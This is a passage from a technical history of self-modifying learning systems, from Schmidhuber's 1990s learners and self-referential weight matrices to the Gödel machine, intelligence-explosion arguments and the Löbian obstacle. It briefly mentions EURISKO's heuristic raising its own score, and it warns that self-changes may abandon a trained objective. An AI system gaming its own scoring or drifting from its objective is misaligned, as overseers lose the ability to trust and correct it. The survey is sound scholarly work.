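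Schmidhuber and colleagues say that a system learns to learn if it measures how early learning affects later learning and uses the results to select learning strategies. The success-story algorithm meets this definition because of how it works, even if the learner's later changes are no better than its earlier ones, so meeting the definition does not show that its learning improved.

### Later tests

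Few other researchers took up the method. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, still described it as "waiting to be re-discovered".

The most thorough later test is *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019), from the University of Southampton. It uses a version of incremental self-improvement close to the one in Schmidhuber's *A General Method for Incremental Self-Improvement and Multi-agent Learning in Unrestricted Environments* (1999). The learner reached just over 30 per cent of the best possible reward per step on ten easy mazes and about 2 per cent on ten difficult ones. A recurrent neural network trained by Q-learning reached about 70 per cent on the easy mazes and about 40 per cent on the difficult ones. The self-modifying learner had mostly learned to prefer one direction, which fits the suspicion that the 1994 maze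 learners made little use of their inputs.

The Southampton researchers also built a combined system, in which a self-modifying program controlled when to use and train the neural network. On the difficult mazes it had the highest average reward, because it could bypass the network in dead ends where the network got stuck. But its advantage over the network alone was not statistically significant. The researchers noted that the success-story algorithm evaluates sequences of changes as a whole, so a slightly harmful change can survive alongside a very useful one. They also found that the number of surviving changes jumps at the end of a run, because the latest ones have barely been tested. The counts from the 1990s probably include some of these barely tested changes.

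A small online experiment by cybertronai, *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, applies the undo rule to an ordinary learner that has to reach four goals in turn in a tiny maze. Over ten runs, the learner solved 83 per cent of its late trials with the rule and 70 per cent without it, but starting afresh for each goal worked every time. The rule also had to be made more lenient, because under the strict version each new goal reduced the reward so abruptly that the computer undid nearly everything the learner had learned.

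In 2020 Schmidhuber wrote that the method had "worked well in challenging experiments" but did not guarantee that the self-improvements were the best possible. He said this was why he designed the Gödel machine in 2003. That machine changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful.

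## 2001 to 2026: self-changing weights in working networks

In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and two colleagues put into practice part of what the 1993 papers had only derived. They used gradient descent to train a neural network that ran its own learning algorithm. But the network's weights stayed fixed while it learned, so it did not modify itself.

### Learning in the activations

Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell had argued in 1990 that a recurrent network with constant weights can still learn. A simple learner might have one adjustable weight, *w*, and a formula that changes it after every error. In a fixed-weight network, the activity of one unit represents *w*. The unit feeds its activity back to itself, so the value carries over from step to step, while other units compute each change and add it. The fixed weights encode the formula, and that unit's activity holds what the network has learned.

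Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, started from this idea but did not build in a formula by hand. They viewed any recurrent network as a potential learner, and one with random weights as "simply a very inefficient learning machine". Gradient descent on the weights then improves the learning algorithm the weights encode.

The training sequences had to reward learning during the sequence, as in the 1993 design, so they covered all 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR. The network received 256 random examples of one function, and then the function changed without warning. A third input supplied the correct answer to the previous example.

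After about 20 million training examples, the network learned a new function in about ten steps. That is close to the best possible, because identifying the function for certain requires seeing all four combinations of inputs, which takes 8.3 random examples on average if the combinations are equally likely. A larger network learned quadratic functions of two variables from 30 to 35 examples each.

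The only type of recurrent network that succeeded fully was long short-term memory (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had published in 1997. Its memory cells feed back to themselves with a weight of exactly 1, so a stored value does not fade, and gate units control when new information enters. Younger and colleagues thought that meta-learning needed both features.

They also looked at the memory cells to see what the networks had learned. The Boolean network labelled each of the 16 functions with a four-digit binary code, a method that would not work for a large set of functions. The quadratic network produced a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps since the function had changed. The researchers believed this signal gave early errors more influence, much as an engineer might start with a high learning rate and then lower it.

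A large language model can also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) treat the term "in-context learning" as a new name for the same approach in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*. The model predicts the next word, and its next input reveals the correct answer one step late, as the third input did in 2001.

Activations can store much less than weights, though. To use its weights well as memory, a network has to be able to change many of them at once. The 1993 design could not do this because it addressed only one weight per step.

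### Changing a whole matrix without addresses

The solution was the outer product, which Schmidhuber had tried in one version of the 1991 fast-weight networks and used again in 1993. The outer product of two lists of numbers, written ⊗, is a table of every product of a number from the first list and a number from the second. Adding this table to a weight matrix changes every entry in one step.

Modern versions usually combine it with the delta rule, which corrects an existing response instead of simply adding to it:

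new *W* = *W* + β · (*v* − *W*·*k*) ⊗ *k*

Here *k* is the key, an input pattern whose response should change, *v* is the value, the desired response, and β is a learning rate. For example, let *k* be (2, 1), *v* be (7, 11) and β be 0.2. The matrix *W* starts with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its response to the key is (2, 1), which is (5, 10) short of the value.

| | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
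| First row | 1, 0 | +2, +1 | 3, 1 |
| Second row | 0, 1 | +4, +2 | 4, 3 |

The new matrix maps (2, 1) to exactly (7, 11) and still maps (1, −2), which is at right angles to the key, to itself. The key therefore works like an address, but it selects a direction in the input space rather than a numbered connection. A small error in the key only slightly alters the change, whereas a wrong bit in a 1993 address sent the change to an unrelated weight. This probably makes the method much easier to train by gradient descent.

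In every outer product, the changes to the rows are all multiples of a single row. In the table, for example, the second row changes by twice as much as the first. An arbitrary change to a matrix with 100 rows and 100 columns can therefore take up to 100 such updates, which is still far fewer than the 10,000 separate writes needed to change each weight by its address.

Interest in the method revived in 2021, when Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber showed that "linear" Transformers perform the same calculation. Linear Transformers are variants of the architecture behind today's large language models, and their memory stays the same size however long the input is. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the 1991 network as an early linear Transformer, but notes that researchers recognized this only in retrospect. The equivalence is mathematical and does not show that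 the Transformer's inventors drew on the earlier work.

Schlag and his colleagues also added the delta rule and called the resulting network DeltaNet. Its slow weight matrix produces keys, values and learning rates, which change a fast weight matrix. Like its predecessors from 1991, DeltaNet cannot change the slow matrix while it runs.

### The self-referential weight matrix of 2022

Irie and colleagues removed this restriction by merging the two matrices. Their self-referential weight matrix (SRWM) follows four equations at each step:

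*y*, *k*, *q*, β = *W* · φ(*x*)

*v̄* = *W* · φ(*k*)

*v* = *W* · φ(*q*)

new *W* = *W* + σ(β) · (*v* − *v̄*) ⊗ φ(*k*)

In the first equation, the matrix turns the input *x* into the answer *y*, a key *k*, a query *q* and a number β that sets the learning rate. The second and third equations feed the key and the query back into the same matrix to get the old value *v̄* and the new value *v*. The fourth equation is the delta rule. The function σ keeps the learning rate between 0 and 1, and φ turns a list into positive numbers that add up to 1.

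In effect, each update brings the matrix's output for the key closer to its output for the query. The values have one entry for every row of the matrix, so an update changes the rows that produce keys, queries and learning rates as well as those that produce answers, and so changes the rule that produces the next update.

A matrix with a single column shows how quickly this can build up. Suppose its four weights are 2 for the answer, 1 for the key, 1.5 for the query and 1 for the learning rate, the input is always 1, and φ is left out. The query exceeds the key by 0.5 and the learning rate is σ(1), or 0.73, so every weight rises by 0.73 × 0.5, or about 37 per cent. This makes the key, the query and the learning rate larger, so the next two rises are 74 and 259 per cent. The first four outputs are 2, 2.7, 4.8 and 17. In the real design, φ limits such growth by keeping keys and queries from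 becoming large.

The four weights in this example always keep their proportions. So do the rows of a full-sized matrix with one learning rate. If one row starts out as twice another, it stays that way whatever the network does. In practice Irie and colleagues used four learning rates, one each for the parts of the matrix that produce answers, keys, queries and learning rates, so that the parts can change at different speeds and the proportions between them are not fixed.

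The self-referential weight matrix (SRWM) keeps some of the 1993 design. Its key corresponds to the old modifying units and its query to the analysing units, and gradient descent still sets only the matrix's initial values for each sequence. But the 1993 network could write any number to any weight, one weight at a time, while the SRWM changes all its weights at every step and can write only what it can already produce in response to a query. The SRWM also has no special input for errors. In the image tests, it receives the correct labels as ordinary inputs and must learn how to use them.

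A larger difference is that the SRWM is only one component of a network. In the experiments it replaced the attention layers of a Transformer, while the image-processing layers and the other Transformer layers had ordinary weights that stayed fixed after training. Irie and colleagues split each layer's 256 units among 16 small matrices, which gives about 13,000 self-modifying weights per layer. One of their models had three such layers, so about 40,000 of its 3.6 million parameters were self-modifying. By the standard of the 1993 papers, in which the network was meant to control all its weights, about 99 per cent of this model is conventional.

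### Images and games

The first tests used few-shot learning, in which the network sees a few labelled images from each of five classes and then classifies another image. The classes are new and their labels are assigned at random each time, so the network has to learn them during the sequence. The images came from Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and Mini-ImageNet, a set of colour photographs.

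In a harder test, Irie and colleagues gave the network a stream of images from one collection followed by a stream from the other, and they tried both orders. The network had to label every image as it arrived and got the correct label one step later.

| Test | DeltaNet (% correct) | SRWM (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per class | 47.0 | 47.0 |
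| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per class | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| Joined streams: Omniglot first | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| Joined streams: Mini-ImageNet second | 50.4 | 53.3 |
| Joined streams: Mini-ImageNet first | 50.7 | 53.5 |
| Joined streams: Omniglot second | 92.2 | 92.9 |

On single datasets, the SRWM and DeltaNet perform about equally. The small differences mean little, because the published margins of error cover the choice of test images but not the variation between training runs, which is large here. With some random starting weights, a network never did better than guessing. However, the SRWM matched DeltaNet on one-shot Mini-ImageNet with fewer parameters (3.6 million versus 5.5 million).

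In the joined streams, the SRWM beat DeltaNet on Mini-ImageNet by about three points. The lead was almost as large when Mini-ImageNet came first as when it came after the switch, so it cannot be due mainly to recovering from the change. Irie and colleagues took the 53.3 per cent after the switch as evidence of rapid adaptation, but another explanation they give may be better. DeltaNet uses the same slow weights for both collections, while the SRWM can adjust how it learns to suit the kind of image, which would help in either position.

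Training on the joined streams was difficult. Many networks got stuck after learning only to guess an unused label whenever a new class appeared, and never learned to use the corrections. Large batches of training sequences helped most. Schmidhuber's 1993 worry about local minima was evidently justified, though here the researchers could get around them.

The other tests used ProcGen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, so researchers can test a player on levels it has never seen. One network learned six games together over 300 million steps. Irie and colleagues compared the SRWM with several alternatives, including a version whose weights could not change during play and one that discarded its changes every 50 steps.

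| Network | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| SRWM, no self-modification | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| SRWM, changes discarded every 50 steps | 28.5 | 16.1 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| SRWM | 34.6 | 20.0 |

Self-modification clearly helped here. The version without it had only 9,000 fewer parameters out of 968,000, so size does not explain the difference. The changes helped only when they accumulated over a whole game. The gain was largest in Bigfish, where the SRWM scored 9.0 on new levels and the version without self-modification scored 4.7. Their scores were close when each network trained on Bigfish alone, which suggests that self-modification mostly helped one network play several different games.

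The case for self-reference is weaker, because DeltaNet also changes its weights during play and scored only 1.4 points lower on new levels. Both networks' scores varied by more than that between runs and sets of levels. In another experiment, the researchers made DeltaNet's slow matrix self-referential and tested it on four games in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The score on training levels rose from 51.8 to 59.0, but on new levels only from 38.0 to 38.5.

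These results show that a network benefits from changing its weights while it runs, and that gradient descent can train a network that also changes the rule for changing them. They give only modest support to the idea that changing the rule adds much benefit. In the games, the learning rates that the network set for itself varied little, staying between 0.50 and 0.65. A more direct test of the idea would freeze the parts of the SRWM that produce keys, queries and learning rates, and let only the part that produces answers change.

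Irie and colleagues did not claim to have measured self-improvement, and they left the design of tasks that could measure it to future work. They also warned that a network's changes to itself are not guaranteed to preserve the objective it was trained for.

### When a fixed network can do the same

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little difference between fixed-weight and self-referential networks. A fixed-weight network with enough memory can imitate any self-referential one by storing the changing weights in its activations. Kirsch and Schmidhuber add that a self-referential network can also imitate a fixed-weight one by leaving some of its weights unchanged. Each type can therefore do whatever the other can, as long as an outside optimizer sets the initial values. The LSTM of 2001, for example, ran a learning algorithm without changing any weights. One type may still be easier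 to train, but this argument does not show which.

Self-reference is most useful when no outside optimizer improves the fixed weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber concede in a footnote that even then, a network might work with some weights fixed at random values, as long as it could change enough of the others.

They propose a method called fitness monotonic execution for this case. It begins with one randomly initialized network, using an update rule close to the SRWM's, and then repeats three steps:

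1. Choose a network from the collection, with a strong preference for those that have earned more reward per step.
2. Run it for 1,000 steps, during which it acts and changes its own weights.
3. Add the changed network to the collection.

Nobody specifies how the weights should change. If two networks play equally well but one tends to ruin itself when it changes, that network's descendants will score badly and seldom be selected again. Selection can therefore favour good ways of changing as well as good behaviour. Autoconstructive evolution, where programs construct their own offspring, uses much the same idea. The success-story algorithm also kept or undid a learner's own changes according to reward, but it followed a single history. This method keeps up to 10,000 recent networks and can return to any of them.

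In the first experiment, a network had to choose between two slot machines, one that always paid 1 and one that always paid 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the method had found a network that always chose the one that paid 1. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did just as well. This is unsurprising because the task needs only a fixed preference for one machine.

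In a second version, the good machine changed at random intervals. Networks that received the reward as an input learned to switch, while those without it did not. The method thus produced a simple learning procedure without gradient descent.

In Cartpole, where a player moves a cart to balance a pole on it, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing and reached about 100 steps of balancing. Kirsch and Schmidhuber took this as a sign that selection had found better strategies for self-modification and not only better ways of balancing. Outer products may also simply be a better source of variation for this task than random noise, even in a network that has not yet improved. A useful control would let networks change their behaviour but keep their way of changing fixed.

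Kirsch and Schmidhuber rightly called their tests "minimalistic", since each network had three layers of 32 units and the tasks are among the easiest in reinforcement learning. They also left open whether fitness monotonic execution should count as an optimizer. It does not specify how to change a network, but it is still a top-level rule written by people, like those of the 1990s, and it determines which networks run.

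### Learning not to forget

The next line of work used the SRWM for a different goal, preventing catastrophic forgetting, which is the tendency of neural networks to lose one task when they learn another. Researchers have designed many learning algorithms to prevent it, usually by penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Irie and colleagues instead trained self-referential networks to learn their own algorithms for preventing it.

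The network reads labelled examples of task A, which change its weights, and then examples of task B, which change them again. Gradient descent adjusts the starting weights to minimize the sum of three errors:

error on A after reading A + error on B after reading A and B + error on A after reading A and B

The third error penalizes forgetting. Without it, accuracy on the first task fell to about 20 per cent after the network learned the second, the same as guessing among five classes. Adding this error let the network retain the first task. In one case, learning to classify photographs improved its performance on handwritten digits, which it had learned earlier.

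Forgetting was absent at the start of training and grew as the networks became better at learning new tasks from examples, apparently because a procedure that overwrites old knowledge is easier to find than one that preserves it. The extra error term prevented the forgetting, since the same self-referential networks forgot without it. Irie and colleagues say the method could in principle train any network that processes sequences. Self-reference suits the problem because a network that never stops learning has to keep updating all its weights somehow, but the experiments do not show that self-reference is necessary.

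The strongest results came from Split-MNIST, a standard test of five successive tasks, each with two handwritten digits. In the harder version, the network has to choose among all ten digits at the end. Plain gradient descent reaches 19.5 per cent accuracy because the network retains only the last pair. The learned algorithm reached 84.3 per cent, compared with 79.0 for the best other method that also stored no old examples.

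That network had the advantage of extra training on sequences of five tasks, though with Omniglot characters instead of digits. The researchers also used a set of MNIST images to choose which version of the network to test. It scored 84.3 or 84.5 per cent on the easier form of Split-MNIST, depending on details of training. The score dropped to 75.2 per cent when they chose the version by its performance on photographs from another collection.

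The method did worse on more varied images. On simplified versions of two tests, it reached 68.3 and 61.5 per cent, while methods built around large pre-trained image models score above 80 per cent on the full versions. It is also hard to scale up, because every task adds its examples to the sequence and the number of error terms grows from 3 for two tasks to 15 for five.

The researchers also could not tell how the learned algorithm worked, whereas a designer who writes a rule against forgetting knows what the rule is. Even the researchers' small network had 128 changing matrices to inspect, and they found its weight changes very hard to interpret.

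### Nested Learning and its successors

The idea reached a much more prominent setting in 2025 with *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues), a paper mostly by Google researchers. It describes a model as a set of learning processes inside one another, each with its own memory and speed. Training on a large body of text is the slowest, and adapting to the current input is the fastest.

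From this point of view, a weakness of an ordinary Transformer is that the three weight matrices that turn each word into a key, a value and a query stay fixed after training. In the first layer, the word "bank" therefore produces the same key in a text about rivers as in one about money, although keys in later layers can depend on the context.

Behrouz and colleagues replace most of these fixed matrices with small memories that change as the model reads. Separate memories produce the keys, the values, the learning rate η and a retention rate α, which determines how much of the old contents to keep. Another memory stores the content itself. Every memory also generates the target for its own update, by applying itself to the current value *v*. For the simplest kind of memory, a single matrix *M*, the rule works out as:

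new *M* = α*M* + η · *M*(*v* − 2*k*) ⊗ *k*

Written in the same form, the SRWM's rule is:

new *W* = *W* + σ(β) · *W*(φ(*q*) − φ(*k*)) ⊗ φ(*k*)

Both apply the current matrix to a combination of two patterns and write the result back at the key. The main additions are gradual forgetting, through α, and separate memories that can each have a more complex structure than a matrix. Behrouz and colleagues name Schmidhuber's work of 1993 and 2003 and the 2022 SRWM as the inspiration for memories that generate their own values, so the resemblance in this case comes from documented borrowing.

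Their layers are slightly less self-referential than the SRWM, because the matrix that produces queries stays fixed. Training from outside also sets each memory's initial contents. The model divides its input into chunks and uses the same version of each memory to produce all the keys, values and rates within a chunk, so changes to how it learns take effect only at the next chunk. This saves time by letting the computer process a whole chunk in parallel, which the step-by-step updates of 1993 would not have allowed.

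The complete model, Hope, combines these layers with a chain of other blocks that change at different speeds. Behrouz and colleagues report that it learned new categories of text more accurately than other continual-learning methods. But for these tests they started from Llama, an existing family of Transformer models, and adapted it with a technique they had developed for the multi-speed blocks. The results are therefore probably better evidence about those blocks than about self-modification.

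Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the contribution of self-modification more directly in *VisionHOPE*. They used the same kind of layer to recognize images, with five memories that change as the network scans a picture. One version classified 82.3 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. They then trained versions in which some of the memories stayed fixed within each image while the content memory kept changing.

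| Memories that change within an image | Images classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| All five | 82.3 |
| All except those for learning and retention rates | 82.0 |
| All except those for keys and values | 81.9 |
| Content only | 81.7 |

The earlier studies lacked this kind of control. The network gained 0.6 points from being able to change how it learns, slightly less than it gained from scanning images in four directions instead of one. The effect is plausible, since each memory contributes something, but it is small and based on a single result for each version.

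The experiments also showed that self-modification can easily become unstable. When Peng and colleagues removed a limit on the size of the updates, the numbers in the network grew uncontrollably early in training. A memory that grows produces larger keys and values, which can make it grow further, as in the example with outputs of 2, 2.7, 4.8 and 17. The limit caps the step size at (1 − α) divided by the distance between the key and the value. If that distance is 0.5, the cap is 0.2 for a memory that retains 90 per cent of its contents (α = 0.9) and 0.02 for one that retains 99 per cent.

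Peng and colleagues prove that this limit, together with a second one that rarely comes into play, keeps a memory's overall size from increasing while the network scans an image. The guarantee makes training possible but rules out many changes that a less restricted network could make to itself. The network also resets every memory to its learned starting point before each image, so nothing it learns about learning from one image carries over to the next.

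*Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) also uses a modified version of the 2022 SRWM, in programs that draw samples by building them up step by step. The SRWM keeps track of the choices made so far, and the paper reports that alternatives of a similar size generally did worse. In this version, some of the weights that govern the updates change only through gradient descent, which partly restores the division between slow and fast weights that the SRWM had removed.

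A more radical experiment uses no gradient descent during self-modification. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), researchers give a language model access to its own weights and the ability to run itself. The model reads weights, reasons about them, writes new values and compares the edited version with the original. It has a set of practice problems, and it succeeds if it answers more problems of the same kind correctly after its edits.

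This set-up is in some ways closer to the 1993 network than the SRWM is, because the model can look up particular weights by name and decide what to write there. But the 1993 network started with random weights and would have had to discover every useful change from scratch. A language model has already learned a great deal through gradient descent and can use that knowledge when it decides what to edit. In some of the published examples, a repaired copy of the model correctly answers questions about images that a damaged copy had got wrong. Finding such a repair by reasoning alone is a real achievement, although it restores a lost ability rather than adding a new one.

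## From the Gödel machine to the debate on an intelligence explosion, 2000 to 2017

The learners described so far were attempts to make a machine improve its own learning. A separate discussion, which began in 1965 and developed mostly outside machine learning research, concerned what would happen if a machine became better than people at designing machines. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 eventually connected the two, more than the thesis of 1987 or the network of 1993 did.

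### Good's argument and seed AI

I. J. Good, a wartime code-breaker alongside Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

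History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the idea. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) mentions a related, earlier idea in John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution", in which people design machines that design ever smarter machines.

Good's argument contains no learning algorithm. The machine need not modify itself, since it could build a separate successor. The explosion begins only once a machine outdoes human designers, whereas the learners of 1987 and 1993 were supposed to start with almost no ability and improve from there.

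Chalmers restates the argument in three premises. There will be machines as intelligent as people, then machines more intelligent than any person, and then machines as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last step is the explosion. Drew McDermott, an artificial intelligence researcher, objects that the gains might shrink. If one generation adds 10 points on some scale of intelligence, the next 5, the one after that 2.5, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that the argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least some fixed amount. This makes the logic sound, but McDermott can still doubt that every generation could build such a successor.

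Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first approached the subject through computer speed. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, he supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are themselves machines, they work faster after each doubling. The first doubling then takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete.

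From 2001 onwards, Yudkowsky turned in his writings to software and the idea of a seed AI, a program that starts out well short of human ability in most respects but understands its own design well enough to improve it. The improved version can then make further improvements. A seed AI is much closer to Schmidhuber's designs than Good's machine is, because it starts improving early and changes its own program.

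The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought seed AI to a far larger readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom summarized the dynamics in a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system does nearly all of this work itself, so that optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and at a steady rate if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. McDermott's shrinking gains correspond to recalcitrance that rises faster than intelligence. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is more useful for identifying where people disagree than for resolving the disagreement.

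### How the Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber developed the Gödel machine after the success-story algorithm, which could never establish that a change had caused the reward that followed it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

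The initial program has two parts that run in parallel. One interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. People also supply a utility function *u*, usually the expected total reward from the present to the end of the machine's lifetime.

The proofs start from axioms, which describe:

- the hardware, for example that the instruction pointer goes up by one at each step unless there is a jump
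- the rewards and costs, for example that a certain input adds 3 to the total reward
- whatever is known about how the environment reacts
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation
- the machine's initial state, including its program
- the utility function

Schmidhuber points out that a program can store a full description of itself, because software can contain a routine that prints the software.

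The proof searcher tries out short programs called proof techniques. Only six special instructions can affect a proof. They add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to two earlier theorems, delete a theorem, propose a replacement program, turn part of the machine's current memory into a theorem, or check whether the search has succeeded. No combination of them can put an invalid step into a proof. The memory instruction is included because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output.

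The search succeeds when the last line of a proof has this form:

*u*(switch to the replacement at time *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*₁)

If *t*₁ has not yet passed, the machine sets a switch, waits for *t*₁ and hands control to the replacement. The replacement can overwrite almost everything in memory, including the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function. But it can adopt a new utility function only if the machine has proved that the change is better according to the old one. This prevents the kind of cheating seen in EURISKO, where one heuristic raised its own score.

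The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of carrying on with the search, which includes any better replacement the machine might find later. Suppose a machine has a million steps left and earns 0.01 points per step. It has found a replacement that takes 1,000 steps to install and earns 0.02. If it keeps searching, it will find one that earns 0.03 after another 100,000 steps. (A real machine would not know this in advance. The example also ignores the time needed to install the later replacement.)

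| Choice | Calculation | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Install the 0.02 program and stop searching | 999,000 × 0.02 | 19,980 |
| Keep searching with the old program | 100,000 × 0.01 + 900,000 × 0.03 | 28,000 |
| Install the 0.02 program and keep searching | 100,000 × 0.02 + 899,000 × 0.03 | 28,970 |

The first choice would double the machine's rate of reward, but the machine rejects it because waiting would yield more. It accepts the third, which also delays the search by 1,000 steps but yields more reward in the meantime. The proof only has to show which side of the inequality is larger and does not have to contain any of these totals.

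Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. A method that accepts any improvement can get stuck with a mediocre program, but the Gödel machine must first prove that it would not do better by waiting. The theorem follows almost directly from the inequality, and "optimal" means only that the rewrite beats whatever this proof searcher would have found later, as judged by this utility function and these axioms. A much better program may exist that the searcher would never reach. Schmidhuber also assumes that the axioms do not contradict one another. In practice they must also be true, because a consistent description of the wrong computer would yield valid proofs but bad rewrites.

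In theory, the design solves the credit assignment problem that the 1987 thesis had left open. A proof that a change is useful must account for all the later changes it leads to, so one proof covers every meta-level at once. The design also lets the learner alter more of itself than earlier designs did. The 1993 network could not change gradient descent, nor could the programs of 1994 change the success-story algorithm. In the Gödel machine, the requirement for a proof is part of the program, and the machine can remove it if it first proves that doing so is useful. In Schmidhuber's example, the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action for ever, so the machine may sensibly delete its proof searcher and become "dumb".

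### What exists of it

*Gödel Machines* is a theoretical paper and reports no experiments. In 2011 and 2012, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published plans for an implementation, including a small programming language for programs that inspect themselves as they run. They did not produce a machine that proved and carried out a useful rewrite. In the 2020 retrospective, Schmidhuber mentions experiments with the success-story algorithm and with a search method called the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), but only mathematical results for the Gödel machine.

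OOPS is the closest thing to a working component of the Gödel machine, which can use it to search for proofs. OOPS saves every program that solves a task. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that build on the latest saved one and the other half on programs that start from scratch.

Schmidhuber's 2017 slides, *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, describe a test of OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. OOPS first practised on 30 simpler tasks with strings of symbols. It then took about a day to solve the puzzle with two disks and three days with three. On the fourth day it had a general program that solved every size up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves. The program began by making the instructions of an earlier solution more probable, which altered the search that was producing it. Schmidhuber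 estimates that the earlier practice made the solution about 1,000 times quicker to find. The test shows that a search can benefit from changing itself, but OOPS was searching for a puzzle solver and tested its candidates by running them, without proving anything about its own future.

### Are useful proofs within reach?

The standard objection to the Gödel machine is that it may never find a useful proof. Its initial searcher uses a form of Levin search, which is very slow to find long programs. If the language has 20 equally likely instructions, and the right proof technique is a program of 20 instructions that runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes more than three trillion years at a billion steps a second.

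Schmidhuber proves that this searcher has the best possible order of complexity, meaning that it is slower than the best technique by at most a constant factor, however hard the problems become. In this example the factor is 20 to the power of 20. He criticizes earlier methods by Levin and by Marcus Hutter, then a colleague at IDSIA, for hiding enormous constants in the same way. He defends the Gödel machine on the grounds that it can rewrite its own search procedure and remove the slowdown, while theirs are fixed. But it has to find the first such rewrite with the slow searcher.

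He also replies that people face the same limits, since they cannot prove that an unprovable change is useful either. This is true but somewhat beside the point, because people seldom demand a proof before they change how they work, and instead try things out, as the learners of the 1990s did. A stronger reply is that the machine need not search blindly. Designers can give it a good theorem prover and many ready-made theorems, and Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which theorems would be the most useful. Better theorem proving greatly weakens the objection for changes to software, such as a faster version of a routine. It helps less with a robot in an unfamiliar building, where somebody must first write axioms about the building that are both true and strong enough to support a conclusion.

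Even unlimited computing power would leave some improvements out of reach. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no procedure that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. They construct a candidate program that runs the procedure on itself. The candidate performs badly if the procedure accepts it and well if the procedure rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The Gödel machine avoids this contradiction because it ignores any improvement it cannot prove, a limitation Schmidhuber had acknowledged in 2003.

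Replacing proofs with tests of limited length has a different drawback. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that each raise the test score but lower the true score. A proof about the whole future would rule out such a chain, which is a good reason to want such a proof if one can be found.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty that arises even with ordinary improvements. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, deals with an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action achieves its goal. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule, perhaps on a faster computer. The agent could justify this if it could prove that whatever the successor proves is true, since the successor's actions would then achieve the goal, but it cannot prove that.

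The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be the set of axioms and rules the agent uses, and write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem says that if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* already proves *P*. So *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only for statements *P* that it can already prove.

The derivation uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself:

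1. Let *S* be equivalent to □*S* → *P*. Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence.
2. If *T* proves *S*, it also proves □*S* → *P*. Hence □*S* → (□□*S* → □*P*).
3. If *T* proves something, it can prove that it does. Hence □*S* → □□*S*.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □*S* → □*P*.
5. By assumption □*P* → *P*, so □*S* → *P*.
6. Line 5 is equivalent to *S*, so *T* has proved *S*. It can therefore prove □*S*, and by line 5 it proves *P*.

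Let *P* be a falsehood such as 0 = 1. If *T* could prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. An agent that could prove that all its own proofs are correct would therefore be able to prove anything, so its having proved a statement would be no reason to believe it.

The agent can still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Suppose *T*₁ consists of *T*₀ plus the statement that the theorems of *T*₀ are true, *T*₂ adds the same statement about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that reasons with *T*₁₀ can approve a successor with *T*₉, which can approve one with *T*₈. The process was supposed to make each generation more capable, but each would reason with weaker axioms than the last, and after ten generations no further step would be possible.

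### What it means for the Gödel machine

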